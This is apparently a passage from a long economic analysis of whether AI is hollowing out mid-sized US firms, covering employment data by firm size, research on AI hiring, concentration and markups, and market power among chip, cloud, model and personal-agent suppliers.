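The figures for November come from Haver Analytics and ADP Research's *Small employers have something to tell us*, those for February and March from Trading Economics' *United States ADP Employment Change*, and those for July from Haver Analytics. Over February and March together, small businesses added 146,000 jobs and large ones added 7,000, while mid-sized ones lost 26,000. But in January businesses with 50 to 249 employees added 37,000 jobs while large ones cut 18,000 (Trading Economics' *US Private Sector Adds More Jobs Than Expected* (2026)), and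 mid-sized businesses were growing again by June. If AI were hollowing out the middle, the losses would probably have lasted longer than two months.

There is also no sign in pay growth that mid-sized employers are in unusual trouble. In ADP's November 2025 figures, the median annual raise for people who stayed in their jobs was 4.7 percent at firms with 50 to 249 employees, 4.9 percent at firms with 500 or more, and 2.5 percent at firms with fewer than 20.

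ADP's size groups may not always refer to whole firms, since ADP Research calls the small ones "establishments". An establishment is a single workplace. Official figures by establishment size classify each branch of a company by its own size, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, so a 100-person warehouse owned by a giant retailer counts as mid-sized. Workplaces with fewer than 50 people account for over 40 percent of US employment, but firms with fewer than 50 account for 26.6 percent, according to TechInformed.

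The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small firms accounted for half of net job creation* (2026) counts whole firms, but it divides them at 250 employees. Firms below that size created 52 percent of net new jobs between mid-2020 and the end of 2022, and 47 percent from then until September 2025. They have held slightly less than half of private employment since 1993, so 47 percent is roughly what they needed to keep their share. Between April and September 2025, they lost 360,000 jobs, while larger firms lost 231,000.

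A cutoff of 250 employees puts a corner shop and a 200-person agency in the same group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Firm size percentage share of gross job gains and losses* divides firms into nine size classes. In the last quarter of 2024, firms with 50 to 499 employees accounted for about 54 percent of net job growth, while employment at firms with 500 or more fell slightly. This is the opposite of hollowing out, but the result is fragile because net growth is a small difference between two large flows. These mid-sized firms had 23.5 percent of gross job gains and 22.3 percent of gross losses. If their share of losses had been one percentage point higher, their share of net growth would have been about 30 percent.

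The share of jobs at smaller firms has declined slowly before. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Entrepreneurship and the U.S. Economy*, firms with fewer than 250 employees had 50.7 percent of private employment in 1993 and 47.7 percent in 2001. A fall of a few tenths of a point a year could therefore be a return to that trend.

Oregon publishes a finer breakdown. *A Snapshot of Oregon Firms by Size Class* (Grimoldby, 2026) reports that firms with at least 50 employees had 61 percent of the state's private-sector workers in March 2026, the same percentage as in March 2024 (Krumenauer, 2024, *A Snapshot of Oregon Firms by Size Class, 2024*). The number of such firms fell by about 3 percent over those two years, while the number of smaller employers fell faster. Firms with 500 or more employees had 28 percent of workers in 2025 (Oregon Employment Department, *A Snapshot of Oregon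 Firms by Size Class, 2025*), which leaves about a third for mid-sized firms with 50 to 499 employees. These figures show no sign that Oregon's mid-sized firms are collapsing, though one state can't represent the whole country.

### Firm counts and exposed industries

National firm counts are less useful because almost all firms are tiny. Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story* gives 5.58 million US firms with 1 to 499 employees in 2023, up from 5.53 million in 2022. A chart in Apollo's *2.3 million firms in the US with more than 5 employees* (2024) shows only 88,023 firms with 100 to 499 employees in 2021. If 5,000 of those had closed, the total for firms with 1 to 499 employees would have fallen by less than 0.1 percent. The 2023 count also comes too soon after ChatGPT's release to show much.

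A more demanding test is whether mid-sized firms lost more ground in industries with high AI exposure. Employment in professional and business services, which include advertising, law and IT consulting, declined during 2026, while construction, education and health care added jobs every month (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). That is consistent with an effect of AI, but natural resources also lost jobs, and few would attribute those losses to AI. These figures aren't broken down by firm size, so the decline in professional and business services could have come mostly from large companies like Accenture, from ten-person consultancies or from firms in between.

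Data on sales by firm size are even harder to find. The Census Bureau's *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025) covers sales by size class and the concentration of the largest firms, including firms not listed on the stock market. Its data describe 2022, so they provide a good baseline but can't test generative AI's effects. The next Economic Census covers 2027, and its tables will come out in about 2030 if they take as long to appear.

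### AI hiring and concentration

The first research on AI and concentration examined older forms of AI. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) studied listed US companies between 2010 and 2018, when AI mostly meant machine-learning systems that made predictions from a company's own data. Large firms were more likely to invest in AI and grew more when they did. Industries whose share of AI workers rose faster also became more concentrated.

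In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) repeated the test and extended it to 2025. They measured AI hiring with Lightcast's database of online job advertisements, which covers 60 to 70 percent of US job postings. They counted a posting as AI-related if it mentioned skills such as machine learning, or newer ones such as prompt engineering. AI's share of postings rose from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to over 2.5 percent in 2025.

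They then compared narrow industries within the same broad sector to see whether faster growth in AI hiring went with larger changes in concentration and markups. The regressions adjust for each industry's initial sales, employment and wages. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of AI hiring, converted from the paper's coefficients.

| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
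|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| HHI | +30% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Markup | +5.3% (significant only at the 10% level) | +4.2% |

The coefficient for the top firm's sales share fell from 0.081 to 0.001. The later estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, so it rules out a link as strong as the earlier one but not a small one.

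The markup result is less solid for the early period. These regressions leave out industries with fewer than five listed firms. When Firooz and colleagues include those industries, the link between AI hiring and markups disappears for 2010–2018 but remains for 2019–2025, at about 3.6 percent. The concentration results hold in both samples. The best-supported finding is therefore that since 2019, AI hiring has been associated with rising markups but not with rising concentration.

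### Why these are only correlations

Factors other than AI could raise both AI hiring and concentration. Suppose demand for online shopping surges. The leading retailer gains sales because it already has the best warehouses, and it hires machine-learning engineers because it has money to spend. AI hiring and concentration would both rise in its industry even if the engineers achieved nothing. Comparing industries within a sector controls for changes that affect the whole sector equally, but not for a boom in one industry.

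The link's disappearance is just as hard to interpret. The years from 2019 include a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates, which changed market shares independently of AI. Job postings may also have become a worse measure of AI use as more companies bought subscriptions instead of hiring people to build AI. The regressions could then miss adoption that is helping small firms catch up.

### What listed companies leave out

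Firooz and colleagues calculate concentration only from the sales of listed companies, of which there are few. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, matched job postings to company accounts and obtained a sample of 4,695 listed firms over 14 years. Even if all of them had 100 to 499 employees, they would make up about 5 percent of US firms of that size.

A hypothetical industry shows what can go wrong. Five listed firms each have 10 percent of sales, and fifty private mid-sized firms each have 1 percent. The private firms then lose half their sales to the listed firms.

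| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each listed firm's true share | 10% | 15% |
| Private mid-sized firms' combined share | 50% | 25% |
| HHI for the whole industry | 550 | 1,140 |
| HHI from listed firms only | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The industry's true HHI doubles and mid-sized firms lose half their business, but the figures for listed firms don't change. Conversely, if private firms took sales from one struggling listed company, the listed-only HHI would rise, even though the industry as a whole might have become less concentrated.

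A zero correlation among listed firms is evidence that AI hiring has not helped the largest of them increase their lead over the rest. Because the correlation covers only listed firms, it doesn't show whether private firms with 200 employees have kept their customers.

### A model in which concentration rises and then falls

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain why the link might have faded. In it, firms differ in productivity and each sells its own variety of product. A firm can produce with ordinary labour alone, or pay a fixed cost to also use AI and workers with AI skills. Because of the fixed cost, the firms that adopt AI are those above a certain level of productivity.

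When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it cut their costs further and take sales from everyone else, which raises concentration. AI also becomes worth its fixed cost for some smaller firms, which adopt it and win sales back. The first effect is stronger while few firms use AI, so concentration rises at first and falls once adoption has spread far enough.

A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows how a large firm's market share can rise when it adopts AI first, then fall back as smaller firms follow. One large firm sells $20 million and eight smaller ones sell $10 million each, so the large firm has 20 percent of the market. Adopting AI raises a firm's sales by 50 percent. If only the large firm adopts, its share rises to 27 percent ($30 million of $110 million). If four of the smaller firms also adopt, its share drops to 23 percent, and if all eight do, it returns to 20 percent.

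A fall in the fixed cost produces the same hump for a slightly different reason. It does not directly benefit firms that have already paid the cost. The first new adopters are among the largest tenth of firms, so that group's share rises. Later adopters come from outside the group, and its share falls.

Concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. The Census Bureau measured adoption at about 18 percent last winter, so Firooz and colleagues conclude that further adoption should reduce concentration. Adoption has since reached 25 percent, which would put the economy well past the peak.

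The hump also appears when firms can train AI on their own data. Large firms produce more data, but in the model this advantage isn't strong enough to stop smaller adopters from catching up.

### How the model sets markups

In the model, larger firms face customers who are less sensitive to price. If *q* is a firm's output relative to the economy's total, scaled so that a typical firm is close to 1, a price rise of 1 percent costs the firm *e* percent of its sales, where

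*e* = 7.21 × *q*^(−0.24)

A firm with *q* = 1 has a sensitivity of 7.21. The exponent controls how quickly sensitivity falls with size, and equals a second parameter, 1.73, divided by 7.21. The most profitable markup follows the standard formula, *e* / (*e* − 1).

| Relative output | Sales lost after a 1% price rise | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 7.2% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 1.20 |
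| 4 | 5.2% | 1.24 |

For example, if *q* = 2, then 2^(−0.24) is about 0.85, so the sensitivity is 6.1 and the markup is 6.1 / 5.1, or 1.20. A firm that doubles its relative size from 1 to 2 raises its price by only about 3 percent relative to its cost.

The average markup can therefore rise in the model while the largest firms lose share. When cheaper AI drives adoption, firms just below the top tenth can expand and raise their markups at the expense of firms that don't use AI, and the sales-weighted average markup rises steadily. When a lower fixed cost drives adoption, the average markup rises at first and later falls, because the last firms to adopt are smaller and have lower markups. Firooz and colleagues infer from the positive correlation in the data that cheaper AI has been the main driver of adoption.

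However, this mechanism is probably too small to explain the data. A firm with *q* = 1 would have to grow to about 2.5 times its initial relative size to raise its markup by 4.2 percent, the increase in the regressions for 2019–2025. Growth on that scale among leading firms would normally raise concentration, but the same regressions show no increase. Something other than size has probably been raising measured markups.

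### How far the forecast depends on the calibration

Firooz and colleagues calibrated their model by choosing five of its parameters so that its results would match real figures, such as the share of firms using AI. They took the rest from other studies or assumed them. The calibrated model has an adoption rate of 15.2 percent, below the target of 18 percent. That puts it almost exactly at its turning point, where a small change in the parameters could decide whether the next adopters raise or lower concentration.

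The measured adoption rate depends on the survey question. In late 2025, the economy was on the rising side of the hump by the Census Bureau's older, narrower question and on the falling side by its new one. The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues found a far higher rate than either, and a model calibrated to that rate would probably have a different turning point.

The timing is also a problem for the model. The Census rate was well below 15 percent for most of 2019–2025, so the model predicts that AI still raised concentration in those years, though perhaps more weakly, but the regressions show no link.

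Firms in the model are also far more equal in size than real ones. The largest 15 percent of firms use AI and employ 34 percent of workers, whereas TechInformed's figures show the largest 5 percent employing about 73 percent. The model also assumes that productivity varies little, so a firm one standard deviation above average is only about 10 percent more productive. That number comes from research on how much firms' productivity fluctuates, not how much firms differ from one another. If the largest firms were as dominant as they are in reality, adoption by small firms might erode their share much less.

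The model's "top 10 percent" is a very broad group in the United States. Apollo's counts imply that about 11 percent of employers have 20 or more staff, so the top tenth includes nearly every mid-sized firm as well as Walmart. A fall in that group's share could mean that either Walmart or mid-sized firms lost sales to small firms. Firooz and colleagues also find the hump for the top 1 percent, but that group still includes many firms with a few hundred employees.

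The model also fixes the number of firms, so none can close or start up. It therefore doesn't cover hollowing out through failures, takeovers and thousands of new one-person businesses. Late adopters could plausibly erode an early lead regardless of these details, but the 15 percent threshold depends on them and gives little reason to be confident that concentration is about to fall.

### Cheap computing and language models

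A different explanation for the change since 2019 is that the technology changed. In *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2026), firms learn from raw data only if they have enough computing power to process it. Without that power, more data overloads a firm and makes it worse off. Cheaper computing therefore helps firms that already have a lot of data.

Mihet and colleagues found that cheaper computing power, rented from providers such as Amazon Web Services, favoured large, data-rich firms and raised concentration, according to a summary by Firooz and colleagues. For example, a retailer with records of ten million purchases could use rented machines to predict demand for each product in each town, while a retailer with five thousand records would pay the same price for the same machines but have too little data to learn much.

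Developers train language models on other people's text, so a small retailer can ask one to write product descriptions or draft a supplier contract without owning any examples. An earlier version of the study, *Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025), states more generally that access to processed data can substitute for computing power and makes industries more dynamic. The improvements that led to today's language models reduced concentration and helped smaller firms that used little AI.

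This fits the fading correlation and explains why results from before 2019 are a poor guide to generative AI. But language models can both replace raw data and process it. An insurer can now easily analyse thirty years of claims files, which it could not when they were scanned letters and handwritten notes. If the most valuable uses of AI involve a company's own records, the advantage could return to data-rich firms. A mid-sized insurer with 300 staff might then do better than a start-up but worse than a national rival.

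Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Firooz and colleagues cite Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024), who found that industry concentration in China rose with AI adoption. The OECD's July 2026 study, which draws on several firm-level datasets, suggests that generative AI offers opportunities to smaller firms but also gives advantages to firms that already have stronger capabilities. The OECD bases this conclusion on firms' exposure to generative AI, not on changes in their sales, so it is closer to a forecast than an observed effect.

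### Firms that use AI and firms that develop it

The OECD found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. It did find faster markup growth among firms that patent AI inventions, particularly in information and communications technology, where AI is often the product they sell. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated.

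This could explain part of the San Francisco result. A company that advertises for machine-learning engineers is more likely to be developing AI than one that buys chatbot subscriptions. In a broad sector such as information, the industries with the fastest growth in AI hiring may be those whose companies sell AI or build it into their products. Their rising markups would then be weak evidence about markups at the hotels and law firms that use the technology. Regressions that separated developers from users could settle this, and would be more useful than another estimate for all industries together.

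### AI that sets prices

AI can also raise markups by helping firms set prices. Adams and colleagues count a job as an AI pricing job if the advertisement asks for AI skills and contains the word "pricing". Such jobs rose from 0.12 percent of all pricing jobs in 2010 to a peak of 1.61 percent in 2021, and were at 1.34 percent in early 2024. The share rose in most industries, led by transportation and information. Over the same period, all pricing jobs fell from 0.93 to 0.59 percent of postings, which may mean that software replaced some people who set prices by hand.

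Uber, the ride-hailing company, provides a check on the measure. In its first years, it used simple rules to raise prices at busy times, and it automated the process in 2012. It began advertising for AI pricing staff in 2013, and these advertisements became a much larger share of its pricing jobs after 2018. This timing roughly matches its public statements about more advanced pricing.

Larger and more productive companies were more likely to adopt AI pricing. Adopters' sales, employment and markups also grew faster between 2010 and 2023, and the correlation was stronger among large firms. To explain this, Adams and colleagues propose that AI helps sellers learn more precisely what each customer would pay, and that the system's fixed cost makes it more worthwhile for large sellers.

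Suppose a hotel has 20 guests and each room costs it $50 a night. Ten guests would pay up to $100 and ten up to $80. If the hotel must charge everyone the same, its best price is $80, which earns a profit of $600. If AI can identify the guests who would pay $100, the hotel charges them $100 and the others $80, and earns $800. Its average price rises from $80 to $90 and its markup from 1.6 to 1.8, although it has the same guests. If every hotel in town did this, markups would rise and market shares would stay the same.

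AI pricing doesn't always raise prices. If ten guests would pay $100 for a room and ten others only $60, a hotel with a single price might charge $100 and leave half its rooms empty. With AI it could still charge the first ten $100 and fill the other rooms at $60, which would lower its average markup.

Adams and colleagues' evidence mostly covers the period before generative AI. Successful companies may also simply hire more specialists of every kind. Job postings miss firms that buy pricing software from a vendor, which small and mid-sized firms are especially likely to do. For example, a 150-room hotel group that rents such software would count as a non-adopter. So the advantage of large firms in AI pricing is probably smaller than it appears from job postings.

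### How markups rise without concentration

Firooz and colleagues measure a firm's markup as its sales divided by its cost of goods sold, which is the direct cost of what it sells. That ratio can rise for different reasons, with very different consequences for customers. In this hypothetical industry, five equal firms each charge $120 for a product with a direct cost of $100, and all five make the same change.

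| Change at all five firms | Price | Direct cost | Measured markup | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $100 | 1.20 | 2,000 |
| AI cuts costs by $10 and firms pass on half | $115 | $90 | 1.28 | 2,000 |
| AI pricing finds customers who will pay more | $126 | $100 | 1.26 | 2,000 |
| $8 of software replaces $8 of wages | $120 | $92 | 1.30 | 2,000 |

Each change raises the measured markup by more than the 4.2 percent in the regressions, and none affects concentration. Only AI pricing makes customers worse off, and customers pay less when costs fall. In the last row, customers and profits are unaffected. The measured markup rises because the firms recorded wages as a direct cost but record the software that replaced them as overhead, even though total costs are the same.

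*Data and Markups*, a theoretical study of data-rich firms, adds that markups reflect compensation for risk and "data barter", in which customers get lower prices in exchange for their data, as well as market power and cost advantages. For example, a shop that offers loyalty-card holders a $5 discount has a lower measured markup, but it also gets their data. If AI makes customer data more valuable, firms may accept lower prices to get it, and measured markups would understate what they gain.

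Policies can also move concentration and markups in opposite directions. In Firooz and colleagues' model, a subsidy of about 3 percent of AI users' revenue leads smaller firms to adopt AI and reduces the share of the largest tenth of firms. It also raises the average markup, because existing users become more productive and keep part of the gain. Welfare still rises, by the equivalent of 0.35 percent of consumption. A competition authority would reach opposite conclusions about whether competition had improved, depending on whether it looked only at concentration or only at markups.

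## The market power of companies that supply AI

A market can have thousands of competing sellers while one of their suppliers collects most of the gains from AI. Suppose a thousand translation companies each charge $100 a document, which just covers their costs. AI cuts the cost to $50, including a $5 fee to the AI supplier, and competition brings the price down to $50. If the translators had no other source of AI, the supplier could raise its fee to $50. The price would then rise to $95, and the supplier would take $45 of the $50 that customers had been saving on each document. The HHI for translation would stay at 10, because it measures only the translators' market shares.

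The translators make no extra profit in either case, so their clients pay for the increase. How much the supplier can charge depends on the alternatives. If a rival offered similar AI for $8 and switching were easy, no translator would pay much more than $8. Firooz and colleagues forecast that wider adoption will reduce concentration, but their forecast omits this risk because their model assumes many competing AI producers.

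### Chips, cloud, models and agents

AI reaches customers through four layers of companies. Chip designers sell to cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out computing power. Model developers use that power to train and run their models, and personal agents use the models to carry out tasks. Google operates in all four. The table draws on the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (June 2026), *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) and *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026).

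| Layer | Serious suppliers | Main costs of entry | Main costs of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, far ahead of the rest | Years of development, scarce factory capacity | Rewriting software made for Nvidia's chips |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, plus smaller firms | Data centres, electricity and grid connections | Moving data and connected systems |
| Models | Eight developers with the best performance for the price, out of 47 | Computing power for training, skilled staff, licensed data | Low for simple requests, higher for systems built around one model |
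| Personal agents | Six large companies | Reaching users who already have an assistant | Losing past conversations and connected accounts |

Nvidia has the strongest position. Küsters and Kullas put its share of AI chips at between 80 and 92 percent. The upper figure seems to come from data on graphics cards, including those in gaming computers, so the estimate of 80 to 90 percent for AI training chips is probably the better guide. Even an 80 percent share means an HHI of at least 6,400. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, a collection of hundreds of software tools that work only with its chips. A rival with an equally good chip still has to persuade programmers to give up tools they have used for years.

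These shares date from 2025 or earlier, and Google's own chips, called TPUs, have since become a larger alternative. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the computing power of TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia could still have kept its share if its own shipments grew as fast.

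Cloud computing is less concentrated. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon had 30 percent of the market, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. Those shares contribute 1,469 points to the HHI, and the total would stay below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, if no other company had more than about 9 percent. The OECD put the top three's combined share at 74 percent in 2023, but it may have defined the market differently, so the lower 2025 total doesn't show that the leaders have lost share. Few newcomers could match the leaders' spending. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

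### Are model developers competing?

Competition among model developers has been stronger than many people expected. In 2024 Küsters and Kullas warned that one company might take the whole market, but they now describe competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers offering the best performance at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically holds that position for only a few months.

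Prices have fallen quickly too, though estimates of the speed vary widely. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

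The estimates probably differ mainly because they track different things. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on each of five tests. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question. A customer gets the full saving only by switching whenever a cheaper model appears and never needing a better score.

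Cheaper models don't always lower the total bill. The OECD's index measures the price per token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token fell by 80 percent and an agent used 20 times as many tokens as a chatbot, the task would cost four times as much as before.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because even a monopolist cuts its price somewhat when its costs fall, and its markup may still rise. The rapid turnover among the leading models is better evidence, because a developer that loses its lead within months has little time to exploit it.

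Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a further limit on prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best ones that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less. A developer can therefore charge a high price only for what its model does better than the leading models of a year ago. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this threat to the leading developers is smaller than it looks, because their own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Open weights do little to reduce the power of the chip and cloud companies, because the models still need hardware to run on.

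The main argument for expecting less competition in future is the cost of keeping up with the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Data costs are also rising. News Corp's licensing deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth over $250 million over five years, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Küsters and Kullas consider such sums manageable for the leading developers but a barrier for smaller ones.

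Many developers also depend on companies that compete with them. Google and Microsoft, for example, rent them computing power and sell their own AI products. Kaltheuner and Saari argue in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (2026) that even when European AI companies succeed, the value tends to flow to American AI developers and, ultimately, to cloud companies. They also point to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which gives the leading chip supplier a role in distributing the cheapest alternatives to its customers' products.

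Model developers currently have less market power than Nvidia, and perhaps less than the big cloud companies. That could change if several of the eight leading developers could no longer afford the next round of training. The 39 developers behind them would provide only limited competition, because most customers with demanding work would not accept a much weaker model.

### Why high revenue is not proof of market power

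Anthropic has grown extremely fast without earning much, according to figures from its accounts in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
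| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, but revenue can grow through higher sales volume alone, whatever the markup. The company told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That reduction, about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue, suggests that customers had alternatives.

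A company can have market power and still make an operating loss. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so it isn't part of marginal cost. If $6 billion of Anthropic's computing bill went on running models for customers, its revenue was about 2.8 times that cost, or about 1.9 times if the figure was $9 billion. Either would be a high markup in most industries, but Anthropic would need much of it to pay for its next model. A lasting markup well above what is needed to cover training would be stronger evidence of market power.

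The third-quarter loss also reflects unusual costs. Gavin (2026), in *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, reports that it included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term agreements for computing power, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. The owners of that computing power could evidently charge a lot for it, which may reflect either market power or scarcity, since chip demand still exceeds supply and prices rise in a shortage even when many sellers compete.

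### Raising prices once customers depend on a supplier

A supplier can charge more than its rivals if switching away from it is expensive. Suppose an agency pays $200,000 a year for AI, a rival would charge the same, and switching would cost $150,000 in testing, rewriting and retraining. If the agency looks three years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $50,000 a year more than the rival before switching saves money. If the rival then halves its price, the supplier has to cut its own to $150,000 to keep the agency. The agency's bill falls by a quarter, and it may not notice that it is paying 50 percent more than the rival charges.

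Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for the tokens they use, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Metered pricing can make it easier for customers to leave, because they can move one task at a time to another model. But the OECD expects security concerns to become more important as companies connect agents to their internal systems, which could raise switching costs and favour large suppliers that sell AI and security together.

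Dependence on a supplier could be a bigger problem for small and mid-sized firms than for large ones. A bank can pay engineers to keep its systems working with two suppliers, then use the option of switching to negotiate better terms. The AI budgets that Baslandze and colleagues found at firms with fewer than 500 employees are too small to pay for a second system. These firms' main protection is that suppliers are still competing for new customers and usually offer everyone the same list price.

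### Competing with customers

An AI supplier can also sell directly to its customers' customers. Suppose a legal software company pays a model developer $30 per user each month, spends $20 on everything else and charges $60. If the developer launches its own legal tool for $45, the software company would lose $5 per user each month by matching that price. Its best response is to find a cheaper model, which is easy only while other developers offer good ones.

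Lawyers would benefit from the lower price at first. They would lose later if the software company closed and the developer raised its price to $70, unless that higher price attracted new competitors.

Suppliers can also favour some customers by giving them earlier access to better technology. Anthropic initially restricted its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD warns that arrangements like this can give the chosen companies an undue competitive advantage. A bank with early access could find and fix flaws in its software months before a smaller competitor, even if Anthropic's only motive was safety.

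### Steering buyers through personal agents

Personal agents give AI suppliers influence over firms that buy no AI. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents that can shop, book and arrange things for their users. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026) warns that one or a few of these companies could come to control how businesses reach customers. Colville, writing for the institute about its findings, expects a dominant agent company to charge merchants high commissions and favour advertisers and partners. Such a company could also use what it knows about people to set individual prices.

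A commission could hurt small firms more than large ones even if every seller paid the same rate. Suppose a hotel room sells for $100 and costs $80 to provide. A 15 percent commission takes three-quarters of the hotel's $20 margin. A large chain that gets half its bookings through its own app pays an average of $7.50 a room, while an independent hotel that gets all its bookings through agents pays the full $15.

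Established technology companies start with an advantage in this market. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft ones, and notes that many of these products steer users towards their owner's services. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) adds that people may find it convenient to use an agent from a company they already know, and that large platforms can buy or obstruct new rivals. But OpenAI and Anthropic have built large businesses without owning a phone operating system or a popular email service. If people use two agents or easily switch between them, an agent that recommends poor hotels, for example, will lose users.

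There is little data on whether AI answers favour large firms. Maney (2026), in *Bad News for Not-Big-Five Accounting Firms*, argues that consolidation in accounting will make smaller firms much harder to find in AI answers. Dynamic Business' *Why boutique law firms can beat the big names in AI search* argues the opposite about law firms. It cites a survey of 1,110 US consumers in which the share using ChatGPT to research lawyers rose from 28.1 to 41.9 percent in a year, while Google's share fell from 86.7 to 71.9 percent. These figures show that AI recommendations are becoming more important to law firms, but not which firms are recommended.

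Commercial deals may already affect what AI shows people. Sine (2026) writes in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* that some licensing agreements between AI companies and news organisations help those outlets appear prominently in AI answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would lose business if people stopped visiting websites. Stronger evidence would come from putting the same request to several AI agents thousands of times, from different places, and comparing how often each firm appears with its share of local sales. Researchers would also need to compare the results with those from ordinary search engines, which may favour well-known firms just as much.

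### Would a bust leave fewer suppliers?

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Companies that borrowed to expand are most at risk. Suppose a small cloud company spent $10 billion on data centres, borrowed $8 billion of it at 9 percent, and earns $1 billion a year after running costs, enough to pay its $720 million in annual interest. If rental prices dropped and its earnings fell to $600 million, it could not pay the interest from earnings, and a larger company might buy the data centres for $4 billion. The buyer would get the capacity for 40 percent of its original price, and customers would have one fewer supplier.

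Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, writes that CoreWeave and other small AI cloud companies have borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand will keep growing very fast. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that big technology firms can bear losses for longer, and that those with cloud businesses are best placed because AI developers depend on them.

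But the big firms are not completely safe. West (2026) told the US Senate that big technology companies once paid for most AI infrastructure out of their revenues, but that the industry now relies increasingly on complex and opaque financing. The big firms' income also depends on AI developers that have promised to spend far more than they earn. If one of these developers, Anthropic, stopped growing, its suppliers would have a problem too. According to Gavin, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure by the end of September 2027, slightly more than four times its latest quarterly revenue. It owes about $378 billion more by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year.

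Past busts sometimes left useful infrastructure that new companies could use cheaply. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the conditions that spread those benefits widely are missing this time, partly because the owners of AI infrastructure are better able to extract money from the companies that use it. It mentions open-weight models as a possible exception. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep using it after its developer fails. Chips lose their value faster than railway track because newer ones soon outperform them, so a large company that buys a failed rival's data centres might gain only a few years' advantage.

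Baker (2026) reports in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that an index of Chinese AI and technology shares fell by 40 percent while Chinese models' share of world use was growing. A fall in share prices evidently doesn't immediately stop companies from competing. But businesses often fail a year or two after their funding stops, so it is too early to tell how many Chinese developers will survive.

### Proposed remedies and their problems

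Interoperability rules would make it easier to change suppliers. Küsters and Kullas suggest that large AI platforms could be required to give users complete, machine-readable copies of their conversations, which a new assistant could read. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues more broadly for open access on equal terms, and notes that today's large platforms supported openness while they were growing and later turned to control.

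Such rules carry their own risks. A year of conversations with an agent may include medical questions and bank details, so a thief who obtained a copy would learn a great deal. The OECD also notes that common standards can strengthen companies already ahead. Rules on equal access to models would have to allow for safety restrictions like the one on Mythos, and regulators might find it hard to tell a real safety concern from an excuse.

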